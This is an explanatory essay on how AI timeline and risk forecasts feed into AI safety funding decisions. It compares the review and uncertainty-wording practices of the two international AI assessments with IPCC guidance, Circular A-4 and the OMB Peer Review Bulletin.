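# Review and Uncertainty-Reporting Standards for Forecasts That Guide AI Safety Spending

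## How AI forecasts reach spending decisions, and what checks they get now

AI safety spending is money that foundations, governments and AI companies spend to prevent harm from AI systems. It pays for research on keeping systems under control, tests for dangerous abilities, security, training for new researchers, and work on law and policy. One of the largest private sources is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures, their main funder, to AI grants in 2026.

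How to divide such a sum depends on when AI will reach the abilities that worry people and how much damage it will do. Nobody knows either, so funders rely on forecasts. Other fields where uncertain predictions guide public decisions have written rules for those predictions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, defines what its authors may mean by "likely", and US agencies must study the costs and benefits of a major regulation before they issue it. Most AI forecasts follow no such rules. Some people want to apply similar rules to AI forecasts. Others think open models and public criticism check the forecasts faster, and still others doubt that the forecasts should guide spending at all.

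### What a forecast states

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability. The stated level matters as much as the date, because changing it can change the forecast even when nothing about the technology has changed. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a median of 2050 for "transformative AI", meaning software with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution, or roughly a tenfold speed-up of world economic growth. Five years later the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the foundation's forecasts in a post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, and one respondent guessed that Cotra would have said 2056 for AI able to kill everyone and run the economy by itself.

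A risk estimate is a stated probability that AI causes a defined harm by a defined date. Many figures called risk estimates don't meet this definition. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in late 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. The remark, as respondents quote it, gives no date for a takeover, and in 2025 they were still guessing how bad an outcome he meant by "takeover".

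Even a well-defined timeline forecast can produce several different headlines. Suppose a forecaster assigns these invented probabilities to the year in which AI first reaches some defined level:

| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 14% | 42% |
| 2030 | 11% | 53% |
| 2031 | 9% | 62% |
| 2032 | 8% | 70% |
| 2033 | 7% | 77% |
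| 2034 | 6% | 83% |
| 2035 | 4% | 87% |
| 2036 | 3% | 90% |
| Later, or never | 10% | |

The mode, the most probable year, is 2028. The median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2030. The 10–90% range runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2036. The forecast has no mean because the last 10% includes the chance that the event never happens, which is one reason forecasters prefer medians.

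Each summary is correct, but each would lead funders to spend differently. For example, a funder who hears only "2028" will think that a fellowship producing its first researchers at the end of 2030 is far too late, although under the full distribution it has a 47% chance of being in time.

Unlike both kinds of forecast, a scenario is a story about one way events could go, and it need not carry a probability. The best-known recent example, *AI 2027*, describes AI reaching human level across most tasks (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) in that year, and many readers took the title for a prediction. A member of the team behind it replied in Yudkowsky's thread that it was "obviously not a confident prediction of AGI in 2027", though 2027 seemed plausible and roughly the most likely year. In the invented table, the most likely year has an 82% chance of being wrong. A detailed story is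 even less probable, because all of its steps have to come true. Five steps, each 80% likely given the one before, have about a 33% chance of all happening.

Calibration and the Brier score help to judge probability forecasts once the outcomes are known. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

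A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without indicating which events are more likely to happen. If three events out of ten occur, a forecaster who gave each one a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Another who gave 90% to those three and 10% to the rest scores 0.01.

Scoring a timeline forecast this way requires turning it into a yes-or-no question; the table above gives 28% for "by the end of 2028". Risk estimates are harder to score. If one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and no catastrophe occurs, their scores on that question are 0.01 and 0.0001. The difference is small, although by a simple expected-loss calculation the first estimate justifies ten times as much spending as the second. Funders therefore can't quickly learn from the forecasters' records which estimate they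 should have believed.

### From forecast to budget

The best-documented route from AI forecasts to spending decisions is through Coefficient Giving. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Claire Zabel launched a team to work out what the foundation should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams are organized by theme and hedge across different possible arrival dates.

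Its grantmakers also write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that, as their timelines shortened, they put more effort into strategy and headhunting to fill gaps for which they had received no good applications. They closed an open call for proposals to free up staff for this work.

These first-hand statements tie a change in grantmaking to a change in forecasts, which is more than most funders offer. They do not show how much money was redirected or what the same staff would have done if the forecasts had not changed. Coefficient Giving also names staff time as the main limit on its impact, so some of the apparent response to timelines may be a response to a hiring problem.

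Yudkowsky makes the much stronger claim in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement held bad timelines and bad estimates of ruin, and that these beliefs "were in control of funding". One respondent had the impression that most of the foundation's AI safety money went to projects aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years and risk higher than 10%, partly because many staff thought those worlds were easier to influence. Another recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to the foundation took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. Neither side produced a breakdown of grants, and the first respondent was unsure how to measure the claim. But if these recollections are right, the published median of 2050 did not guide the grants, and a rule covering only published forecasts would not have applied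 to the forecasts that did.

For governments, the available evidence tends not to link forecasts to budgets. A respondent in Yudkowsky's thread quotes a 2017 paper from Finland's foreign ministry, prepared with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Project. The paper cites a 2014 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and it warns about the small sample and selection bias. The forecast and its caveats therefore reached a government document, but nothing in the quoted passage connects the forecast to any spending.

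In Britain's clearest case, by contrast, public money pays for the assessment. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a regular scientific review of AI risk, and staff at the UK's AI Security Institute help to run its secretariat. In the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe its purpose as letting institutions act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risks. They make no policy recommendations. Finance ministries decide separately how to respond, usually without citing the report.

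AI companies mostly spend on safety in response to test results, with little visible use of forecast dates. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that describe how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. Under a threshold, a company pays for a certain protection once a model can do a certain thing, whereas elsewhere a forecast would guide that spending. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes a later case. In spring 2026, after new models including Anthropic's Mythos had found long-hidden flaws in major operating systems and browsers, developers limited access to selected organisations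 and used the models for defensive work.

All of this involves risk judgements, but hardly any probabilities. "Could not rule out" could mean a chance of one in three or one in a million. Companies also publish timeline forecasts. A respondent to Yudkowsky cites Anthropic's public expectation of a "country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027, but the date alone doesn't show how much of a safety budget depends on it. The clearest example of predictions influencing corporate spending is outside safety. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers and investors guide major investment decisions with scaling laws, which are observed relationships between computing power and model performance.

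Critics of forecasting emphasize this thin record. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* estimates that the field receives tens of millions of dollars a year and argues that the results have not justified the spending.

### Review, wording and sensitivity

People who call for "standards" may have any of three things in mind, and it helps to keep them apart.

A review process determines who checks a forecast, when, and whether they can overrule the authors. In pre-publication review, people other than the authors check the work before release. In post-publication critique, anyone can examine the released forecast, its data and its code. Open Philanthropy did a fair amount of pre-publication review without any outside rule requiring it. Its long reports on AI generally took more than a year and ended with a slow round of expert comment, according to one respondent in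 Yudkowsky's thread. An engineer who worked on Tom Davidson's model of how fast AI might take off recalls that there was a working spreadsheet in December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, responding to feedback and checking robustness before publishing.

A likelihood scale is a fixed list of words, each tied to a range of probabilities, such as "likely" for 66–100%. A confidence rating is a separate label for how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree. Two forecasts can have the same probability but warrant different confidence ratings. For example, a forecast might give a 50% chance that AI automates its own research by 2030, the same as the chance that a coin lands heads, but one good study could change the AI estimate substantially.

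Sensitivity reporting shows how much a result changes when an assumption changes. AI agents can complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 30 minutes, with 80% success, and Bengio and colleagues report that this length has doubled roughly every seven months. At that pace, agents would reach 40-hour tasks about 44 months after reaching 30-minute ones. The United Nations panel puts the doubling time for certain software tasks at four to seven months. With a four-month doubling time, the wait would be about 25 months. Changing this one disputed input moves the date by about a year and a half, but a reader shown only one of the estimates can't see that.

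A forecast can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Ten reviewers may approve a sentence that says "likely" while each has a different probability in mind. A carefully worded forecast may also depend on a single assumption that nobody tried changing.

### What the two main international assessments do now

The International AI Safety Report has the more elaborate review. More than 30 writers produce it, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Outside subject experts read early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to an Expert Advisory Panel, a set of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel. The 18 industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses.

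None of these reviewers can block a sentence. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and chair consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate". The writing team jointly has full discretion over the content, and the chair bears ultimate responsibility. This protects the text from governments and companies, but readers have to trust the writers' handling of objections, since the report's description of the process mentions no duty to answer comments in writing or to publish them.

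There are far fewer checks on wording. The authors write that AI "will likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks and that several paths for progress are "plausible". The front matter, the introduction and the section on capabilities to 2030 give no probability ranges for such words, and the findings have no confidence ratings. Instead, the authors describe the evidence in prose, listing gaps in each section and noting where experts disagree.

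Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030, which the OECD developed with them, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the acceleration scenario, AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive work. The authors call all four scenarios plausible but assign no probabilities. A funder who puts 5% on acceleration and one who puts 40% on it can both cite these scenarios, though they should be funding quite different things.

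Some numerical forecasts accompany the scenarios. Experts in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that runs forecasting panels and tournaments, gave a 50% chance that AI would reach 55% accuracy by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems of a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath. (The UN panel reports that the top score on the benchmark had already reached 88% in 2026.) A separate pilot study asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, generalists with strong track records, gave 8%. Estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, which must refer to the superforecasters because the experts' estimate was already higher. A funder could use this kind of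 sensitivity result to identify a development to watch for and see how much it would change the forecast.

Some of the arithmetic elsewhere is inconsistent. According to the section's key points, the computing power behind the largest models will grow 125-fold by 2030. A few pages later, the figure for the same date is roughly 3,000 times today's level if fivefold annual growth continues. Growth at that rate gives 125 after three years and 3,125 after five, but the text doesn't reconcile the two figures. The stated rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency is two to six times a year, and the upper bound is said to allow equal capability with 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. But a sixfold annual gain comes to nearly 1,300 over four years, and the stated range fits an annual rate of about two to three. These look like mistakes, and they remained after every round of review.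 A small table of results under different growth rates would probably have exposed them.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries, who serve in a personal capacity. They wrote the preliminary report themselves and had full discretion over its content. They took up their posts in February 2026. At the UN briefing on 1 July, co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist, said that they had written it in "about a month and a half", with figures running through May. By contrast, the evidence in February's International AI Safety Report stops before December 2025.

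The report shows signs of haste. Its front matter names no outside reviewers, and its methods have drawn criticism. The panel's members present the text as "a broad consensus" and expect nobody to endorse every point. They describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". Ressa said that with 40 scientists from different backgrounds, "you build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. Ressa meant this as reassurance that the report sets a minimum level of concern, but the process also has a drawback for spending decisions. Money for catastrophic risk depends on the unlikely, disputed end of the distribution, which this kind of negotiation trims, and the report does not record who dissented from what.

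Governments did not negotiate the text. Bengio, the other co-chair, said at the United Nations briefing that people who had watched the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries had advised the panel to keep science and policy separate. States discuss the findings in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The options the panel mentions include a possible source of funding, the Global Fund on AI that the UN Secretary-General has proposed.

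The panel's report does not define a likelihood scale or a confidence rating. The closest thing to a rating is a list of areas in which the members "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including AI's effects on productivity and jobs, and its usefulness to people who want to make biological weapons. Sorting findings into two groups this way is crude, but a funder can act on it.

The United Nations panel handles sensitivity better in one place than its haste would suggest. It presents economic forecasts that differ by an order of magnitude and attributes the differences to assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work. It cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and others whose median forecast had AI adding about 1.2% a year to US productivity growth by 2030, or 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly. Most of the disagreement was within each scenario, about how a given level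 of AI would affect the economy. A better timeline forecast would therefore have settled only a small part of the dispute, which matters when deciding whether to fund one.

The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Agreement between the panel and the International AI Safety Report is weaker corroboration than it would be if the two were independent. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advised on the Safety Report and sit on the panel, and the panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly.

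## The case for formal rules like those of climate assessments and federal regulation

The two main AI assessments leave words such as "likely" undefined, and their writers have no stated duty to answer reviewers in writing. Climate scientists and US budget officials wrote rules for both problems about twenty years ago, and some critics of AI forecasting want to borrow them. These critics argue mostly that review should be proportionate to the stakes. A US agency that publishes a major risk assessment of a pesticide has to name its reviewers, publish their objections and answer them, while a forecast that helps a foundation distribute a billion dollars can be published on a blog without any of these steps.

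The critics differ in which parts of these rules they ask for. The fullest version of their position combines the IPCC's review procedure and vocabulary with the US rules for cost-benefit studies and for scientific review.

### How the IPCC reviews a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists assess the published work over several years, and their text goes through four stages:

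1. The authors write a first draft of each chapter. Any expert who registers can comment on it.
2. They write a second draft, along with the first version of a Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials read. Experts and governments comment on both.
3. They revise again, and governments send written comments on the final draft of the summary.
4. Government delegates meet the authors, usually for about a week, and approve the summary line by line. They accept the long chapters as a whole, without editing them.

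IPCC authors must answer comments on their chapter drafts in writing. Review editors, who did not write the chapter, check that each substantive comment was properly considered. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and answers.

The last stage works by consensus, so one government can hold up a sentence until the others find wording it will accept. Delegates may not approve a statement that contradicts the chapters, and the authors attend and can object. In practice this makes it easier for a government to soften or delete a finding than to reverse it.

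AI forecasters could adopt the requirement to answer review comments in writing without adopting the other rules. The International AI Safety Report gives two conflicting figures for the growth of computing power. Under this requirement, the writers would have had to correct or explain the figures if a reviewer had noticed the conflict. If no reviewer had noticed it, the published comments would show that, and readers could judge how closely reviewers had checked the numbers.

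### Fixed words for probability and for evidence

The IPCC has given its authors guidance on uncertainty since its third assessment, in 2001. The version that it still used for its sixth assessment, completed in 2023, comes from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. They tie seven phrases to probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
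|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

The ranges overlap. Anything "very likely" is also "likely", so "likely" sets a floor of about 66% and no ceiling below 100%. Mastrandrea and colleagues call the boundaries "fuzzy", and they prefer a full probability distribution, or a range such as 90–95%, whenever the authors have enough information to give one. They also forbid a common misuse. "About as likely as not" means a probability near one half, and an author who simply doesn't know may not write it. (They mention evidence that readers shift their interpretation of such words when the consequences are grave,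 a problem that gets its own tests later.)

Confidence is a separate scale, with five levels from "very low" to "very high". To choose a level, the authors first label the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then label the agreement as low, medium or high. The two labels determine what they may report:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
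|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two labels | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two labels | Confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two labels |
| Low agreement | The two labels only | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two labels |

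Confidence rises toward the top right of the table, but no formula converts a pair of labels into a confidence level, so two author teams could rate the same pair differently. The chapter's "traceable account" limits this discretion by explaining how the authors weighed the evidence, what they assumed and how they reconciled conflicting results.

The authors must also match the precision of a finding to what they know. When the processes behind a quantity are poorly understood, they give the two labels and explain what the answer depends on. If they know the direction of a change, or its order of magnitude, they can add a confidence level. If they can defend a range, they may attach a probability to it. The most precise findings give a likelihood for an event or a full distribution, and Mastrandrea and colleagues expect confidence in these to be "high" or "very high".

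Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each assessment author write down an estimate before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on the first view expressed and then become too sure of it. They encourage authors to report the tails of a distribution as well, because an improbable outcome can dominate the risk if its effects are large or irreversible.

### An AI finding under these rules

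Bengio's team writes that AI "will likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" would mean at least a 66% chance, but of what? The sentence has no date, and "a wide range" could mean a tenth of office work or nearly all of it. To rate the claim, the authors would have to choose something measurable. The best-measured candidate is the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, and a version written at the start of 2026 might have read as follows, with invented ratings:

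> In late 2025, AI agents could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 30 minutes, with 80% success. The length of such tasks has doubled every four to seven months (high confidence). If that pace continues, agents will reach 40-hour tasks between early 2028 and the summer of 2029 (high confidence). The pace will hold until then (medium evidence, medium agreement; medium confidence).

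The second and third ratings are separate because Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to judge a conditional finding apart from its condition. Here the writers are nearly certain of the arithmetic but less sure that the trend will last. A funder who reads only "will likely" can't tell which one is in doubt. With separate ratings, the funder can see that studying whether the trend will last would be more useful than another calculation.

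The rewrite also has a drawback, because it covers only software, while the original sentence was about cognitive work in general. Someone planning for the automation of law or medicine learns less from the new version. A supporter of formal rules would reply that such a person learned very little from the original, and that its broad wording obscured how much of the evidence comes from programming.

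Risk estimates are harder to fit into the scheme. In the Forecasting Research Institute's pilot study, the median chance of a sharp acceleration was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The IPCC would call these "unlikely" and "very unlikely". But a single pilot survey is limited evidence, and one group's median is two and a half times the other's. Under the IPCC's rules, authors who judged that to be low agreement could assign neither a likelihood word nor a confidence level. Applied strictly, the climate rules would remove the probability from the kind of estimate that spending against catastrophic risk depends on.

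A modest change would fix this. An assessment could report both medians as survey results, label the evidence as limited and the agreement as low, and endorse neither figure. That is consistent with what Mastrandrea and colleagues say about tails, and a funder could still use both numbers in calculations. Without this change, applying IPCC rules to AI would probably result in fewer numbers than forecasters publish now.

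### Cost-benefit studies under Circular A-4

Climate assessments describe what may happen and leave the choice of response to others. US regulators have to choose a response, so the rules for their analyses deal more directly with decisions. Before an agency issues a regulation with an effect of $100 million or more a year, it prepares a regulatory impact analysis, a study of the regulation's costs and benefits. Circular A-4, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how to write one. OMB bases the circular on Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, and the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act of 2000.

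The agency explains why a rule is needed, compares several alternatives with a baseline in which it does nothing new, and estimates the costs and benefits of each. The requirements for handling uncertainty become stricter as the stakes rise. For every major rule, the agency should disclose the main uncertainties, give ranges around its best estimates, and vary its assumptions and data in a sensitivity analysis. OMB is especially interested in "switch points", the values at which the benefits no longer exceed the costs or a different option becomes the best.

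If the agency can't quantify an important benefit, it can use a break-even analysis to calculate how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. The same method works for an unknown probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million and would reduce the chance of some AI disaster by a tenth, and the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage. If p is the chance of the disaster without the safeguard, the expected saving is 0.1 × p × $1 trillion, which equals the cost when p is 0.2%.

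Disputes about the probability of this disaster don't affect whether to buy the safeguard if the estimates are all on the same side of the break-even probability. A forecaster who puts the chance at 10% and another who puts it at 1% should both buy it, though they will still disagree about how large the whole safety budget should be. The calculation also depends on a guess that the safeguard removes a tenth of the risk, which may be its least reliable number.

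For rules with an economic effect of $1 billion or more a year, A-4 calls for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty, with probability distributions for the important inputs. Typically, a computer draws a value for each input, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. For the software-task trend, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. If every doubling time between four and seven months is equally probable, the median wait for 40-hour tasks is about 35 months from late 2025, with an 80% range of 27 to 42 months. The sensitivity analysis gave only the two ends, 25 and 44 months. The extra precision depends on the assumption that the trend continues, so a careful analyst would give some probability to the trend breaking.

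When scientific uncertainty is too great, OMB lets an agency present separate scenarios without assigning them probabilities. The Safety Report does roughly this with its four scenarios for 2030. But a regulator must also show what each option would cost and achieve in each scenario, whereas the Safety Report makes no recommendations and so has no options to compare.

### Which version of A-4 applies, and to whom

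OMB first issued Circular A-4 in September 2003 and replaced it in November 2023, under President Biden. At the end of January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to rescind the replacement and reinstate the 2003 text, which it did in memorandum M-25-15 on 12 February. The White House's public list of memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, contains no later one on A-4. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, also says the 2003 version is now in use, though he dates the change to January 2025.

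The mandate was still being debated in November 2026. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes two tax-law specialists, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, who want it lifted for rules on taxes and benefit payments. The public record therefore suggests that the 2003 version was still in force in late 2026.

The choice between the 2003 and 2023 versions of Circular A-4 greatly affects the calculated value of preventing a distant disaster. Under the 2003 version, agencies discount future benefits at 3% and 7% a year. The 2023 version had a default rate of 2%, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. Preventing $1 billion of damage thirty years from now is worth about $550 million today at 2%, $410 million at 3% and $130 million at 7%. Under the 2003 version, agencies should also focus on benefits to people in the United States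 and report effects abroad separately, while the 2023 version recommended a global view. Most victims of a worldwide AI catastrophe would live outside the United States. An AI funder who adopts the circular's rules on uncertainty has to decide whether to adopt its discount rates and geographic scope too, and there is no obvious reason to do so.

OMB's peer review of its own 2023 draft shows what supporters hope for. The draft set the default discount rate at 1.7%. Cordes, one of eight reviewers, criticized this as false precision, partly because monetary policy had held interest rates down for much of the period OMB used. He thought 2% was more defensible and leaned toward 3%, with lower and higher alternatives. The final text used 2%. Other people also commented, so his objection may not have caused the change, but anyone can now read it and compare it with the result.

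A-4 binds federal agencies that write regulations, but it does not apply to a foundation's grants or an AI company's safety budget. Its legal force is indirect. OMB enforces it by reviewing draft rules through its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), and nobody can sue an agency merely for departing from the circular. Graham and Noe (2026) explain in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* that courts also put pressure on agencies. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a regulation isn't "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good, and lower courts have since struck down rules whose costs the agency failed to justify. Graham and Noe expect more such rulings. Both worked at OIRA from 2001 to 2006, and they warn that this may bias them.

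They also give a reason for outside review that applies well beyond government. An agency devoted to its mission can develop "tunnel vision", and an office that reviews many agencies' analyses, as OIRA does, can correct for it. AI safety funders have the same problem when they rely on forecasts from people who joined the field because they fear AI, but they have no equivalent of OIRA.

Leiserson and Bryant argue that cost-benefit analysis gives poor guidance on tax and benefit rules because it leaves out the transfers of money that are the purpose of those rules. Copying the format wholesale could cause a similar problem for AI safety grants, which often pay for things that are just as hard to count, such as training a researcher or keeping a policy option open.

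### The Peer Review Bulletin

In December 2004, OMB issued a second set of rules, covering the science that agencies publish (Federal Register, 2005). The rules require agencies to send "influential scientific information" to outside specialists before release. Information counts as influential if it will have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions.

Stricter duties apply to "highly influential scientific assessments". An assessment qualifies if it could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, if it is novel, controversial or precedent-setting, or if it is of significant interest to several agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review* notes that OMB kept much of the power to decide what qualifies. Agencies use the same test in their own procedures. For instance, the US Geological Survey's *OMB peer review requirements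 for influential products* repeats the $500 million figure and describes a public web page where the agency documents its compliance.

A federal forecast of when AI will reach human level would surely qualify as novel and controversial, whatever its financial impact. If the rules applied to foundations, a forecast could also meet the financial test by redirecting slightly more than half of Coefficient Giving's expected AI grants for 2026.

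The agency begins by writing a "charge", a set of specific questions for the reviewers. It must choose people with the right expertise and a range of scientific views, examine their financial ties, and exclude anyone who helped to produce the draft. For a highly influential assessment, it may not use its own scientists, apart from a rare exception for outstanding experts at a sister agency, and it should avoid using the same reviewers repeatedly. The agency gives reviewers enough information about the data, methods and assumptions to understand how it reached its findings. Whenever feasible, it also publishes the draft for comment and holds a public meeting where people can address the reviewers.

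OMB wants reviewers to check that the agency has identified the uncertainties and shown how they affect the conclusions. It suggests that reviewers might also consider the value of information, which is how much learning more before making a decision is expected to improve it. Reviewers are not supposed to say how much precaution is appropriate, because that is a policy choice. For AI, this rule would separate the question of how probable a disaster is from the question of how much anyone should pay to avoid it, which forecasters often answer together.

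Finally, the agency publishes the reviewers' report, along with their charge, names and credentials, and a written response explaining where it agrees or disagrees, what it has changed and why those changes are enough. Like the outside readers of the International AI Safety Report, the reviewers have no veto. Officials make the final decision, but they must publicly record the objections they rejected.

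Several of the Bulletin's exemptions would matter for AI. Companies, universities and nonprofits produce most AI forecasts, and their work is exempt unless an agency adopts it, for example as the basis for a factual finding. An agency can also skip review of sensitive national-security information when it needs secrecy or speed, and of urgent health and safety information. Individual opinions are exempt if the agency labels them as such, and an official could plausibly apply that label to a collection of expert guesses on AI timelines.

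The Bulletin lets agencies facing a deadline postpone review until after publication, and no court enforces it. OMB also tells agencies to weigh the benefits of review against its costs and the delay it causes to public and private action. Even so, the Bulletin comes closer than the IPCC's procedure to something an AI funder could adopt, because it scales review to the stakes and doesn't need the consent of governments.

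### What supporters expect AI forecasters to gain

The simplest argument for formal rules is that they might reduce mistakes in forecasts. The economist Tyler Cowen drew this lesson in Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), after a critic writing as titotal found faults in the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. The critic objected that the model gave about 40% of its weight to a curve that reaches infinity within a couple of years, even if today's AI could manage only tasks lasting nanoseconds. The critic also objected that a simple three-parameter curve fit the historical data just as well and gave drastically different predictions.

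Cowen had said for years that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling", and he called the episode a vindication. In 2023 he had challenged Yudkowsky and the wider AI safety community to produce a mathematical model of the risk. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* records a prediction market on whether he would concede by October of that year that such a model existed.

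Cowen's 2025 post doesn't mention journals, but submission to one is the natural reading of "traditional peer review". A reply, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, also takes him to mean that the model should have gone to a journal, and finds the idea baffling. At a journal, an editor with no stake in the forecast would choose the reviewers, who could insist on changes before anyone relied on the result.

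Cowen's side must also argue that timing matters, because titotal found the errors without any journal. That argument has some merit. A widely read scenario reaches many people who never see the critique, and pages of technical appendices reassure readers who have no time to check them. If a funder changes its plans in the first month, a correction in the third month comes too late. Cowen offers no evidence, however, that reviewers would have found the same errors.

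Authors would produce some of the expected gain in accuracy before any reviewer sees the draft. The UN panel's negotiation "toward the center" is an example of the convergence that worries Mastrandrea and colleagues. If each member had written down a probability first, the panel could have published the spread, and a funder interested in the worst cases could have seen how many members took them seriously.

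The climate record illustrates comparability more clearly than any other benefit of formal rules. In 2001 the IPCC judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It called the human contribution "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. Although the exact claims varied, and the scale also changed at first, a reader can compare the four phrases to see how certainty grew over twenty years.

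AI forecasts offer nothing similar. A funder who wants to know whether expert opinion has shifted since 2020 has to compare forecasts of "transformative AI", "AGI" and "a country of geniuses in a data center", each with its own date and some without a probability. To make forecasts comparable, forecasters would have to agree on a few events to forecast and keep the definitions constant across editions, as well as use fixed likelihood words.

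The hope for greater trust appears most clearly in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). Tucker and colleagues work at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so the criticism comes from people who want it to succeed. The panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it publishes no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture, but that outsiders have no way to check.

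Tucker and colleagues ask the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, including what counts as consensus and what happens to minority views, along with summaries of its meetings and its responses to expert feedback. Where members disagree, the panel should set out the competing positions in calibrated language, so that readers can see how strong the evidence is for each. They also want full declarations of interests and a standing committee that can make members withdraw from a topic. The UN and its member states would have to provide some of the other things they ask for, such as pooled funding that no single donor can tie to a particular output.

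One of their objections applies to the rewritten finding about software tasks. The panel warns that developers assess the safety of their own products, but Tucker and colleagues say the panel's own claims about capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Their example is the doubling time of task length. Mastrandrea and colleagues consider evidence most robust when several independent lines agree. If Tucker and colleagues are right about where the figures come from, "high confidence" was too strong a rating, and a traceable account would have had to include that problem.

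A year before the panel existed in its present form, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a different way to make disagreement visible. Under this proposal from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, experts with no current ties to industry or government would draft an annual report that includes "all credible positions" on each issue. Four specialist working groups would publish every six months, with special reports in between. The proposal doesn't include a fixed likelihood scale, so readers could see from the range of positions that experts differ, but not how probable anyone thinks an outcome is.

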